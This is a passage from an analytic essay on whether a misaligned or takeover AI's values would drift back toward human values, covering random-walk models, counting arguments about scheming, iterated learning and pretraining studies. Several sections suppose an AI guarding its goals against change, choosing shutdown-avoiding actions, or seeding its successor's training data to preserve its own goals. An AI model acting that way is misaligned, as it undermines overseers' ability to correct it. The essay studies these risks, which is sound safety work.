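Suppose the target is a ball of radius 0.5 centred on the attractor, in 100 dimensions, and that every dimension matters. With a spread of 0.1 per coordinate, the AI's values typically sit at a distance of 1, and the chance of finding them inside the ball at any given moment is less than one in a trillion. With a spread of 0.03 they typically sit at 0.3 and are almost always inside. The change from missing to hitting is abrupt:

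| Spread per coordinate | Typical distance from attractor | Share of time inside the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | almost none |
| 0.055 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.045 | 0.45 | 94% |
| 0.03 | 0.3 | almost all |

It is abrupt because the random errors in 100 coordinates largely average out, so the total distance is nearly always close to its typical value. If each change adds noise of 0.01 per coordinate, as in the earlier example, a pull that removes 0.5% of the distance at each change produces a spread of 0.1, and one that removes about 5.6% produces a spread of 0.03.

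Without any pull, an AI that started at a distance of 10 would have a chance below 10⁻¹²⁷ of ever entering the ball. With the weaker pull, 0.5%, it ends up about 1 away and stays near there, outside the ball. If value is fragile, so that near misses are worth little, this may be no better than staying at 10. On Grace's view of small errors, the result could be quite good.

### A pull toward the wrong place

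An attractor can keep an AI's values inside the target most of the time even if it is centred slightly away from human values. If it lies a distance *D* from the centre of the target, the average squared distance between the AI's values and that centre settles at *D*² plus *d* times the square of the spread. This sum has to be smaller than *e*² for the AI to end up inside the target most of the time. With *D* = 0.3 and a spread of 0.03 in 100 dimensions, the typical distance is 0.42, which is within the target's radius of 0.5.

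With *D* = 1, a very strong pull holds the AI's values close to a point outside the ball, so a miss is practically certain. Strengthening the pull makes a miss even more likely, and weakening it reduces the chance only slightly, because in 100 dimensions the extra noise hardly ever carries the values toward the target.

The yes-or-no version gives a similar result. Suppose 19 of the 20 traits come out human-like 99% of the time, and the last only 1% of the time because something selects against it. The chance that all 20 are right falls from 82% to 0.8%. An AI like Yudkowsky's mind without boredom would fit this description if training or self-repair got everything right except the taste for novelty. Its values would then settle a short distance from human ones.

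An AI that guards its goals by undoing most of the gradual changes to its values also pulls them back toward where they were when it began guarding them. *D* is then the distance between those starting values and human values. If the AI guards its goals carefully, the outcome depends almost entirely on where it started.

### No agreed way to measure value space

These calculations all assume that value space has distances and a natural list of independent coordinates, and nobody has shown that it has either. Writers on AI risk have debated a closely related problem in counting arguments, which infer that an outcome is likely because it can happen in many more ways than the alternatives.

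The best-known example concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' goals. Nearly any goal would give a schemer a reason to behave well during training, whereas an honest model needs fairly specific goals to earn the same reward. According to the argument, there are therefore "more" schemers, so training will probably produce one. Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope dispute this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024).

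A parody of the argument applies the same kind of counting to a neural network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions, each with 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to fill in the whole table of answers has about 430 million digits. Researchers trained networks on only 992 of the questions, and nearly all the tables that get those 992 right are wrong almost everywhere else. Counting the tables would therefore lead us to expect the networks to memorise their examples and fail on everything new, but they learned to add.

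Bad networks exist and are not hard to find on purpose. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope describe, trained networks to be nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These lay close to the good networks in the space of possible settings, but ordinary training still found the good ones.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. It works for dice only because people make them so that each face is equally likely to land up. If it were applied to the angles at which a die could come to rest, it would predict that dice often stand on their corners.

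*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. The puzzle has no single answer until somebody specifies how to choose the line, and the essay argues that the same is true of a "random" goal.

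The random-walk model partly avoids this objection because it specifies a process. If an AI's traits really are reset one at a time by fair coins, the figure of 2⁻ᵏ follows without any appeal to indifference. But the objection still applies to the assumptions that the coins are fair and that there are *k* of them. The odds are about one in a million if we list 20 separate human traits, but one in two if we list only "wants people to flourish", and neither list is based on evidence about AIs.

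Whether a random walk has a preferred direction depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose an AI gives 1% of its concern to human welfare, and each change is equally likely to double or halve that share. The drift is unbiased when measured in doublings but biased upward when measured in percentage points, because the next value is either 2% or 0.5%, which average 1.25%. Calling drift "undirected" therefore isn't enough to predict what will happen without specifying which quantity changes and by how much.

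Defenders of counting can reasonably reply that we should count programs instead of tables of answers. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A behaviour with a short specification leaves more of a program's code free to vary, so more programs produce it. Counting programs correctly predicts that networks learn to add. It can still favour misaligned AIs, because "pick some goal or other" is simpler to specify than "be helpful". Carlsmith, writing about scheming, notes that Evan Hubinger, who makes the simplicity argument, measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down. Carlsmith finds that discussions of the subject are often vague about what "simplicity" means and how training is supposed to favour it.

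Under the usual version of such a measure, each extra bit of code halves a goal's weight, so a goal that takes 20 more bits to specify gets about a millionth of the weight. This is similar to the result for the 20 yes-or-no traits. But a description's length depends on the language it is written in. If the basic vocabulary consists of ideas from human writing, "what people care about" might have quite a short description.

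A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* claims that friendly goals make up a tiny fraction of almost any reasonable space of goals, unless very specific information is built into the choice of space. The essay's author replies that among all possible DNA strings that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet animals that clever commonly have legs, because natural selection favours legs. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares AI counting arguments with the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance, which fails because evolution doesn't search at random.

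The critics are right that a figure such as one in a million shouldn't be read as the probability that a real AI ends up with human values. But their examples don't show that drift would lead to human values. Evolution produces legs because legs are useful to animals, and an AI that already rules alone may have no comparable use for kindness. *Counting arguments in AI safety* still treats counting arguments as some evidence, and gives them less weight the further they are from how developers actually train AIs. That seems about right for the random walk too, since it shows what to expect if nothing steers the drift but can't show whether something does.

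### Linked traits and large jumps

The yes-or-no calculations also treat traits as independent, but real traits may come in groups. Suppose the 20 traits fall into four groups of five, and the traits in each group always change together. Without a pull, the chance that all 20 are right rises from one in a million to one in sixteen. With *p* = 0.9, it rises from 12% to 66%. The chance depends on the number of things that can go wrong separately, which could be much smaller than the number of things people care about. Grace's comparison with faces suggests that learned values may be grouped this way.

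But grouping isn't always better. With independent traits and *p* = 0.9, the AI rarely gets everything right, but it has at most three traits wrong 87% of the time. With the four groups, it gets everything right 66% of the time and otherwise has at least five traits wrong. People should prefer independent traits if they could live with three mistakes, and groups if a single mistake would ruin the future.

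Brownian motion also assumes small steps, but many changes to an AI's goals may be large. When an AI trains a successor from scratch, the successor's values may depend little on the AI's own. In the extreme case, each generation draws all its traits independently of the last. The first AI's distance from human values then makes no difference, and every successor has the same chance, *p*ᵏ, of getting all *k* traits right, where *p* is the chance of getting each one right. With 20 traits and *p* = 0.9, ten generations give a 73% chance that at least one successor has fully human values, but a 12% chance that the last one does.

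In the paper clip example, the move from bending metal to casting it was a jump of this kind. The reward and whatever the successor's training happened to find determined where it landed, not the old AI's values or the geometry of value space. If most drift comes from training successors, the probabilities in these formulas describe the training process, and estimating them means looking at the material that process uses.

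## The case that human-written training data pulls values back

A language model first learns to predict human writing, in a stage called pretraining. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, partly by showing it examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Optimists argue that pretraining gives a model human concepts and human habits of choosing, and that later training builds on them. On this view, a fault in post-training would return the model to some human pattern, whereas a random walk could lead it to any set of values.

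Human-written training data could also pull values back in each new generation. Suppose the casting AI builds its successor the way companies build language models now. Before earning any reward for making paper clips, the successor would train on millions of pages in which people care about their children, keep promises and object to cruelty. The next successor would train on the same pages, so an error in one generation's goals might fade instead of adding to earlier errors.

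### A chain of learners

The formal version of this idea comes from the study of how languages change. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain sees data that the previous one produced, chooses a hypothesis about what generated the data, and uses it to produce data for the next. In their paper, a hypothesis is a language and the data are utterances. For AIs, a hypothesis can be a set of values, and the data can be whatever a new AI learns from its predecessor, such as example answers or ratings.

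Each learner has a prior, which gives every hypothesis *h* a probability before any data arrive. After seeing data *d*, the learner works out an updated probability, the posterior, by Bayes' rule:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*)

The learner then samples from the posterior, so it adopts a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 70% seven times out of ten. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chance of finding a given hypothesis far down the chain of learners approaches its prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

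The proof has two steps. Suppose the chance that a learner holds each hypothesis happens to equal the prior. The data it produces are then distributed just as the next learner expects before seeing them, and a Bayesian's posterior, averaged over the data it expects, equals its prior:

Σ P(*h* | *d*) × P(*d*) = P(*h*), summed over all possible *d*

So the prior reproduces itself from one learner to the next. By a standard result about random processes, a chain that can get from any hypothesis to any other, and doesn't cycle between them on a fixed schedule, approaches the one distribution that reproduces itself, here the prior. The influence of the first learner's belief fades with each step, while the prior acts again on every learner.

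Suppose an AI can have one of two sets of values, humane or alien, with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. Each new AI learns from a single observation of its predecessor, which indicates the predecessor's real values 90% of the time. The first AI in the chain has alien values.

If the observation points to humane values, the scores are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the humane set and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the alien set, so the new AI adopts humane values 97% of the time. If the observation points to alien values, the scores are 0.08 and 0.18, and the new AI still adopts humane values 31% of the time. An alien predecessor produces a misleading observation 10% of the time, so its successor is humane with probability 0.1 × 97% + 0.9 × 31%, or 37%. For a humane predecessor, the probability is 91%.

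| Generations | Chance of humane values, alien start | Chance of humane values, humane start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 91% |
| 2 | 57% | 86% |
| 5 | 77% | 81% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% |

Both columns settle at the prior, but the values keep switching. In the long run, about 7.5% of successions go from humane to alien values and the same share go back. An AI that froze its values at some late point would have a one in five chance of freezing alien ones.

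### Conditions on the theorem

The pull is slower when each AI passes on its values more accurately. If each observation is right 99.9% of the time, a chain that starts with alien values has only a 2.5% chance of being humane after five generations, and it takes about 110 generations to reach 40%. With perfect transmission, the values never change. An AI that guards its goals tries to make transmission as close to perfect as it can, so the theorem gives the least assurance about the careful AIs that Omohundro and Salib describe.

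The result also depends on learners sampling their hypotheses. Griffiths and Kalish studied learners who always choose the likeliest one. With the numbers above, such a learner always follows the observation, since 0.72 is greater than 0.02 and 0.18 is greater than 0.08. The prior then has no effect, and the chain is humane only half the time in the long run. If the observation were right only 75% of the time, the learner would choose humane values whatever it saw, and every AI after the first would be humane. The prior also matters when the evidence is ambiguous. If half of all observations fit both sets of values equally, as much everyday behaviour might, the learner falls back on its prior for those observations, and the long-run share of humane AIs rises to 92%.

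Neural networks may be closer to learners of this kind. Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, as choosing the most likely hypothesis. In that case, the human prior would prevail where later training is thin or ambiguous, but a clear training signal in the other direction would override it.

The theorem works in people's favour only if every generation also has the same prior and that prior favours humane values. Griffiths and Kalish define the prior broadly, as everything that affects how easily a learner comes to a hypothesis, including what it has learned elsewhere. Pretraining text can therefore count as part of a language model's prior, but so can the model's architecture and training method, which do not come from human morality. The prior must also favour all the traits that matter together, because a prior that is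 fairly reliable on each trait can still rarely get them all right, like the biased coin in the random-walk model.

### Whether models fall back toward pretraining

If pretraining acts as a lasting prior, it should be easier to push a model back toward its pretrained state than further away from it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, tested this on three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on example answers and saved a copy after each third of the data. Then they trained the earlier copies to imitate the later ones, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, across three datasets, going backward gave the lower training loss, a measure of how badly a model's predictions fit its data. Some gaps were large (0.23 against 0.32) and some were negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). This suggests a lasting prior, though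 a lower loss could also mean that the earlier copies gave more predictable answers.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained two models to write positive film reviews or answer questions safely, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained them on 100 to 2,000 examples of negative reviews or unsafe answers. The models trained on the most positive or safe examples began with the best scores, which then fell fastest. The decline later slowed, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were back near their pretrained state. Scores fell more steeply in larger models and in models pretrained on more text. Both trends support the optimistic view, since later AIs will probably be larger and may be pretrained on more text.

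Ji and colleagues explain this with a theorem about data compression. When a small amount of new training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. There is far more pretraining text than there are examples that teach good behaviour, so the model loses the good behaviour first. They compare the effect to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where nearly all the stretching happens in the weaker spring. The theorem assumes that the data has a particular statistical shape, which they list as its main limitation.

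In the safety experiment, unsafe behaviour came back. Pretraining text contains insults, scams and bomb recipes along with everything else people write, and a model near its pretrained state will produce any of it. The researchers also caused the change themselves, using examples chosen to undo the earlier training. The experiments therefore show that training for good behaviour is easy to undo, which is a problem for developers today, but not that a model whose goals had drifted to something strange would return to human ones if left alone.

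### What people write about AIs

A model acting as an AI assistant may also draw more on how people describe AIs than on how they describe themselves, and much of the writing about AIs is about machines that lie, escape or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), changing only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

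They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would always help with many goals. Only some scenarios had matching synthetic documents.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
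| Added documents on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents on aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

When given two options, the model trained on ordinary human text chose the misaligned action slightly less than half the time. This is weak support for the idea that human writing by itself pulls an AI toward good conduct. Removing text about AI from the training data lowered the rate, which suggests that some of the misaligned behavior comes from what people write about AI. A successor pretrained on today's internet would learn from the same writing.

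The added documents on aligned AIs had by far the largest effect, and it lasted. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with those documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. So pretraining text can have effects that later training doesn't remove. But other language models wrote those documents for the experiment, so the result is stronger evidence that deliberately chosen text can influence a model than that ordinary human writing pulls its values back.

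Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with 15% misaligned choices after post-training against 13%. If late additions have almost the same effect, the prior is easy to set and perhaps easy to reset. The model that read about misaligned AIs was also better aligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, which wouldn't be expected if models simply adopted the behavior they read about. Tice and colleagues tested small models on two-option questions, and their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which is now common at the leading companies.

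### How much later training can override

Post-training can change some values quickly. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four Llama and Qwen models through post-training and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. Another model classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, changed the stances most, and did so early. When the smallest Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, the supportive share rose by 15 points instead.

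Neither dataset was made to teach views on immigration. The chatbot in WildChat was GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers, and 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral. The new models apparently picked up an older AI's manner from its conversations, which is iterated learning on a small scale. Here the data from the previous learner largely outweighed whatever the models had absorbed in pretraining. However, Bhatia and colleagues didn't try to isolate the influence of pretraining, and a stance on immigration is very different from a final goal.

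The next stage, preference training, shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the better one. It usually had little effect on the model's stances, although one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. The pairs in common datasets differ mostly in style and so carry little information about values. Bhatia and colleagues then built 9,453 prompts with answers on opposite sides. One method raised support for immigration by 53 points when the model already leaned that way, but moved it only part of the way in the other direction. Another method, which penalises departures from the starting model, hardly moved it either way. Values set early in post-training therefore act as a prior for later training, and that prior may have little to do with pretraining.

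*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test. Midtraining is extra pretraining on chosen documents before post-training. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both methods led to the same choice, and tested it on cases where they conflicted. The model followed the charter 90% of the time, so earlier training on documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples, as one would expect of a learner with a strong prior and uninformative data.

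When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still stated the rules correctly and expressed a preference for them when asked about the charter in conversation.

The reverse test was less lopsided. A model whose documents favoured profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and 164 contrary examples brought that down to 46%. Pretraining may have supported the profit motive more than the charter, because saving money is familiar from ordinary human writing and the charter isn't. Results with reinforcement learning fit this explanation. When the researchers replaced the ambiguous examples with rewards, all the models that answered without reasoning first drifted toward a small majority of profit-seeking choices, whatever documents they had read. That could be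 a pull toward a human pattern, but the cheapest crew is also easier to find than the one the charter requires.

Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, in a fictional setting, and 190 million tokens is tiny beside the trillions that a large model reads. Concern for people pervades human writing in a way that an invented charter can't match, so it might be much harder to override. Baines and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic found such effects lasted through reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found they tended to disappear once models were trained on reasoning.

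### Models that train on model output

The human share of the training data also seems likely to fall. Language models now write more of the text online, and developers deliberately train new models on the output of older ones. If this continues for many generations, rare features of human writing can disappear, which is called model collapse. Suppose one document in 1,000 expresses some unusual concern, and each generation trains on 1,000 documents drawn at random from the last generation's output. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 contains it. If none does, no later model can learn it from the data. Bhatia and colleagues mention collapse as a longer-term worry about narrow synthetic data. They cite a reply by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who propose accumulating real and synthetic data together so that the human text is never dropped.

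A little arithmetic shows how much human text the mix would need. Say that some concern, such as kindness to strangers, appears in a certain share of human text. Each model reproduces the share it was trained on, with an error of 0.1 percentage points, and the next model trains on a blend of this output and the original human text. The human text then acts as the attractor in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and its share of the blend sets the strength of the pull. How far the concern ends up from its human level depends on whether the errors are random or always point the same way:

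| Human share of the blend | Typical distance, random errors | Distance, errors always the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 0.23 points | 1 point |
| 1% | 0.71 points | 10 points |
| None | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Even a little human text limits random errors. It does much less against a consistent bias, such as a reward that slightly favours flattery or a filter that drops anything hard to score. The arithmetic also holds only if every token counts equally, which the 164 examples contradict. A small amount of training that directly shapes a model's behaviour can outweigh a large amount of text that it only reads.

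### Predicting people and being one

Yudkowsky and Soares object to the whole approach in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another part of their book's online material. They imagine an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar without becoming drunk herself. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would tend to keep her sober, since being drunk would make her confuse one drinker with another. Similarly, they argue, a language model that predicts millions of writers needs machinery for telling them apart, which is different from the machinery needed to be any one of them.

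They add that people predict each other partly by putting themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are built alike. A language model starts with nothing in common with the people it predicts, so it can't use this shortcut. On this view, even a model trained only on humanity's kindest writing would just be imitating kindness, and its kind words would be little evidence of what it would do with real power.

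The drunk is a convenient example because drunkenness makes people worse at predicting. Curiosity or a dislike of cruelty wouldn't obviously interfere with prediction, and it might well be efficient for a model to use the same machinery to represent a value in others and to act on it. An actress also has her own goals apart from the role, whereas it isn't clear that a pretrained model has any goals behind its performance. If it has none, the character that post-training selects might be the only thing choosing actions.

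The charter experiment still gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on models that reasoned before answering, a model that had read the charter documents often went through the charter's rules, sometimes word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them. Either way, it could state human-style values, but they didn't control its choices. To test whether training data pulls *values* back, researchers have to look at what models do when following a value means giving something up, and most of the available tests are questionnaires.

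### Which human patterns

Even if the pull is real and shapes what an AI does, the human record includes conquest, slavery and arguments for both. An AI that had taken over would be in a position very few humans have held, and the record of absolute rulers is not encouraging. The nearest human precedent for dealing with much less capable minds is our treatment of animals, which includes pets and nature reserves as well as factory farms. An AI that copied that pattern might let some humans survive but let few of them live decent lives. People also tend to be loyal to their own kind, so an AI that learned loyalty from them might direct it at its own copies.

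Optimists can reply that people express better values in writing than they show in their behavior. People have written far more to condemn massacres than to recommend them, and children's stories are mostly about sharing and telling the truth. A model that picked up the values people endorse would be safer than one that picked up the values they act on, though nobody has shown which a powerful AI would inherit.

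In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human text makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but they think it hardly matters. They compare this to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the typos. The monkeys' chances improve astronomically, but they will still fail. Yudkowsky and Soares say some drives loosely related to human ideas might survive the growth to superintelligence, but "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target". This repeats the fragility argument, but an AI with a rough, distorted version of "don't kill people" might still leave everyone alive.

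### An AI that chooses what its successors read

The theorem assumes that nobody changes the prior. This is roughly true for human children, who are born with much the same brains whatever language their parents speak. After a takeover, the ruling AI would choose the text, architecture and training method for its successor. It might keep using human writing because that is an efficient way to make a capable mind, and the pull toward human values would then continue. It might also replace the human writing with its own, or modify itself directly without fresh pretraining, and in both cases the prior would drift along with the AI's values.

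An AI that feared changes to its goals would have a reason to tamper with its successor's training data. Salib argues that it can't simply copy its goals into a successor, but the experiments on pretraining text suggest that it could shape the successor's goals by adding documents to that text. An AI that wanted to make paper clips could add documents about AIs that love paper clips, and the results from Baines and colleagues suggest that it should also include a few hundred demonstrations.

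## The case that reflection brings values together

An AI that picks its successor's training text can protect its present goals, but it might first ask whether those goals deserve protecting. People revise their own values when they discover that they had a fact wrong, that two of their principles conflict, or that they decided something in anger. If much of the disagreement about values comes from mistakes like these, agents that correct their mistakes should end up with more similar values. A misaligned AI that reflected for long enough might then come to want a future that people could accept.

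*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) gives examples of what reflection might correct. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is an unconscious robot. Denny would rather buy a grand piano than give $10,000 to a malaria charity, but he would choose differently if he vividly imagined the lives he could save. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and she pays to swap her holiday ticket each time. Only Alfred's mistake is purely factual. Denny and Francene also have to decide which of their feelings to follow, and different minds might choose differently.

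### Rawls, Smith and Yudkowsky

The philosopher John Rawls described how this kind of thinking could reach a stable end, which he called reflective equilibrium. People compare their judgments about particular cases with general principles, and revise whichever they trust less until the two fit. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. These beliefs are inconsistent. Giovanni would drop the third, but someone else might drop the second and start giving money away. Each would then have consistent beliefs, but they would disagree more than before.

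The philosopher Michael Smith held that people have a reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, and that fully rational agents would all converge on the same wants for the same circumstances. If he is right, even an AI that started with alien goals would come to share those wants once it became rational enough.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal for what a powerful AI should aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and it would act where those wishes agree. Because the process starts from human minds, it gives no reason to think that a paper clip AI would reach the same goals by extrapolating its own wishes. Yudkowsky expects that it would not. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism*, he writes that a choice of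 goals has "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning that self-examination could settle on many different goals.

### The coherent Caligula

The usual counterexample to Smith is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who wants above all to torture people for fun. He has his facts right and his values don't conflict. Sharon Street, who made the example central to her work, thinks such a person is possible and has conclusive reason to torture, because an agent's reasons depend on the values it happens to start with. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, holds that some moral judgments are true from the standpoint of anyone who values anything at all. If she is right, Caligula must be making a mistake.

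It is hard to say where Caligula's reasoning goes wrong. With full information, he would know exactly how much his victims suffer, and he enjoys their suffering. Vivid imagination would lead Denny to give to charity, but it would add to Caligula's pleasure. If Caligula felt a little pity for one prisoner, he could become more consistent by getting rid of it. Nobody has shown that a mind like this could exist, and real tyrants tend to deceive themselves about a great deal. But defenders of Smith or Korsgaard still need to name his error, and it can't be that he ignores other people's pain, since he attends to it closely.

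An AI that wants wire is a more plausible example than Caligula because it doesn't need a taste for cruelty. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. Examining this goal gives the AI no reason to drop it. A human observer might ask why such a clever machine can't escape a silly preference, but the AI could ask the same about the observer's love for their daughter.

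### Judging a process by its own results

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong found a weakness in reflective equilibrium. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, he points out that the process stops when a set of values no longer gives any reason to change it. This stopping rule doesn't refer to the person's original values, so it ensures that the result will be stable but not that the person would once have called it good.

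Errors make this worse, because a process that only stops at stable points will end early if a mistake happens to land on one. Armstrong's example is someone trying to reconcile preserving human cultures with protecting individual freedom, which is difficult. Discarding either value makes the problem much easier, and a value discarded this way is unlikely to come back.

This differs from the random walk over yes-or-no traits, in which a lost trait could return the next time it was picked at random. Suppose an AI has 20 concerns and settles 100 internal conflicts, and each settlement has a 1% chance of permanently removing any given concern. On average about seven concerns survive, and the chance that all 20 do is about two in a billion. With a 0.1% chance of removal, all 20 survive 14% of the time. Careful reflection could preserve a lot, but long reflection requires extreme care.

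One commenter on Armstrong's post suggests forbidding any resolution that makes a morality simpler, as a safeguard. Another replies that someone with separate moral rules for different races would become both simpler and more consistent by dropping the distinction, so the safeguard would block an obvious improvement. A third argues that a morality that has lost a value isn't consistent with the original one, and that good reflection restates old values in more accurate terms instead of deleting them. That ideal is reasonable, but an AI that checks only whether its present values fit together wouldn't notice that a value was missing.

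The reflected agent's approval of how it got there is also a weak test of whether the reflection went well. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith observes that anyone able to brainwash him into wanting only paper clips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Less drastic influences raise the same difficulty. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call this effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. The order in which someone reads books could also affect the values they end up with, even if they eventually read them all.

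An agent could instead use its present preferences to choose a method of reflection, but its preferences about methods may conflict too. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by voting under the best system. He comes to think that people partly create their values by choosing, and that no ideal version of themselves has settled in advance what those values are.

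He does allow for limited agreement among his possible idealised selves. Few of them would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximising helium, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake for him. A commenter proposes reflecting in small steps, each approved by the self that takes it. This would rule out sudden conversions, but it might still lead somewhere bad, because a series of changes that each look like an improvement can end up worse than the starting point, just as Francene loses money overall through trades that each look good to her.

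### Ten metres and a hundred miles

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people's existing agreement about many things is no reason to expect reflection to resolve their remaining disagreements. They picture reflection as at least partly a random walk. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres must still be near each other, but that is no reason to expect them to be close after each has walked 100 miles.

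If each picks a random direction and walks straight, they will typically end up 14 metres apart after the short walk and 140 miles apart after the long one. If each turns in a new random direction every 10 metres, they will end up only about a mile apart after the long walk. The comparison is therefore most worrying if reflection keeps going in the direction it started. It might, since people who accept a principle tend to apply it to new cases, but they also meet objections that make them turn back.

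MacAskill and Moorhouse give other reasons not to rely on today's agreement. Health, wealth and freedom help with almost any aim, so people with different final values can all favour them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying preferences matters will both want hospitals. If they had the technology to create any kind of life, the first might fill the world with undifferentiated bliss that involved hardly any preferences, which would have little value to the second. Pressure to conform also produces agreement. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

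### Two utilitarians

Even people who reach the same moral theory might want different futures. In the Forethought essay's example, two people reflect and arrive at classical utilitarianism, which ranks futures by their total pleasure minus pain. They still have to decide what pleasure is, which sizes and types of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has ever had. If no moral facts settle these questions, MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason to expect the same answers. They compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

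Carlsmith imagines utilitarians splitting into factions that want "hedonium-1" or "hedonium-2", slightly different versions of perfect pleasure. If value is fragile, each faction would see a universe full of the other's version as nearly worthless. He also compares classical utilitarians with negative utilitarians, who aim to minimise suffering. They think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

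MacAskill and Moorhouse call such open questions free parameters. A moral view needs to specify what makes a life go well, what else is good, how to trade these goods off against each other, and a mathematical rule for whether twice as much of a good thing is twice as valuable. The method of reflection has free parameters too. Anyone using it has to decide how to settle conflicts, how much to trust intuitions over simple theories, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far to move from their starting point.

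A few open questions are enough to leave people with different values. Suppose there are ten such questions, each with three defensible answers. Two people who answered at random would agree on all ten about once in 59,000 tries. If their shared nature made them agree on each question 90% of the time, they would agree on all ten 35% of the time. An AI that agreed with a person on each question half the time would match them on all ten about once in a thousand tries. These figures assume that the questions are independent and that every one matters, and both assumptions make convergence look less likely.

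MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely if there are moral facts for reflection to discover. Without such facts, in their view, resolving contradictions and correcting factual errors would not be enough to bring people to exactly the same view. Their conclusion is about reaching a mostly great future, which they argue separately is a narrow target. People who reflected and settled on different utopias might still agree not to kill everyone.

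### Whether humans would agree with each other

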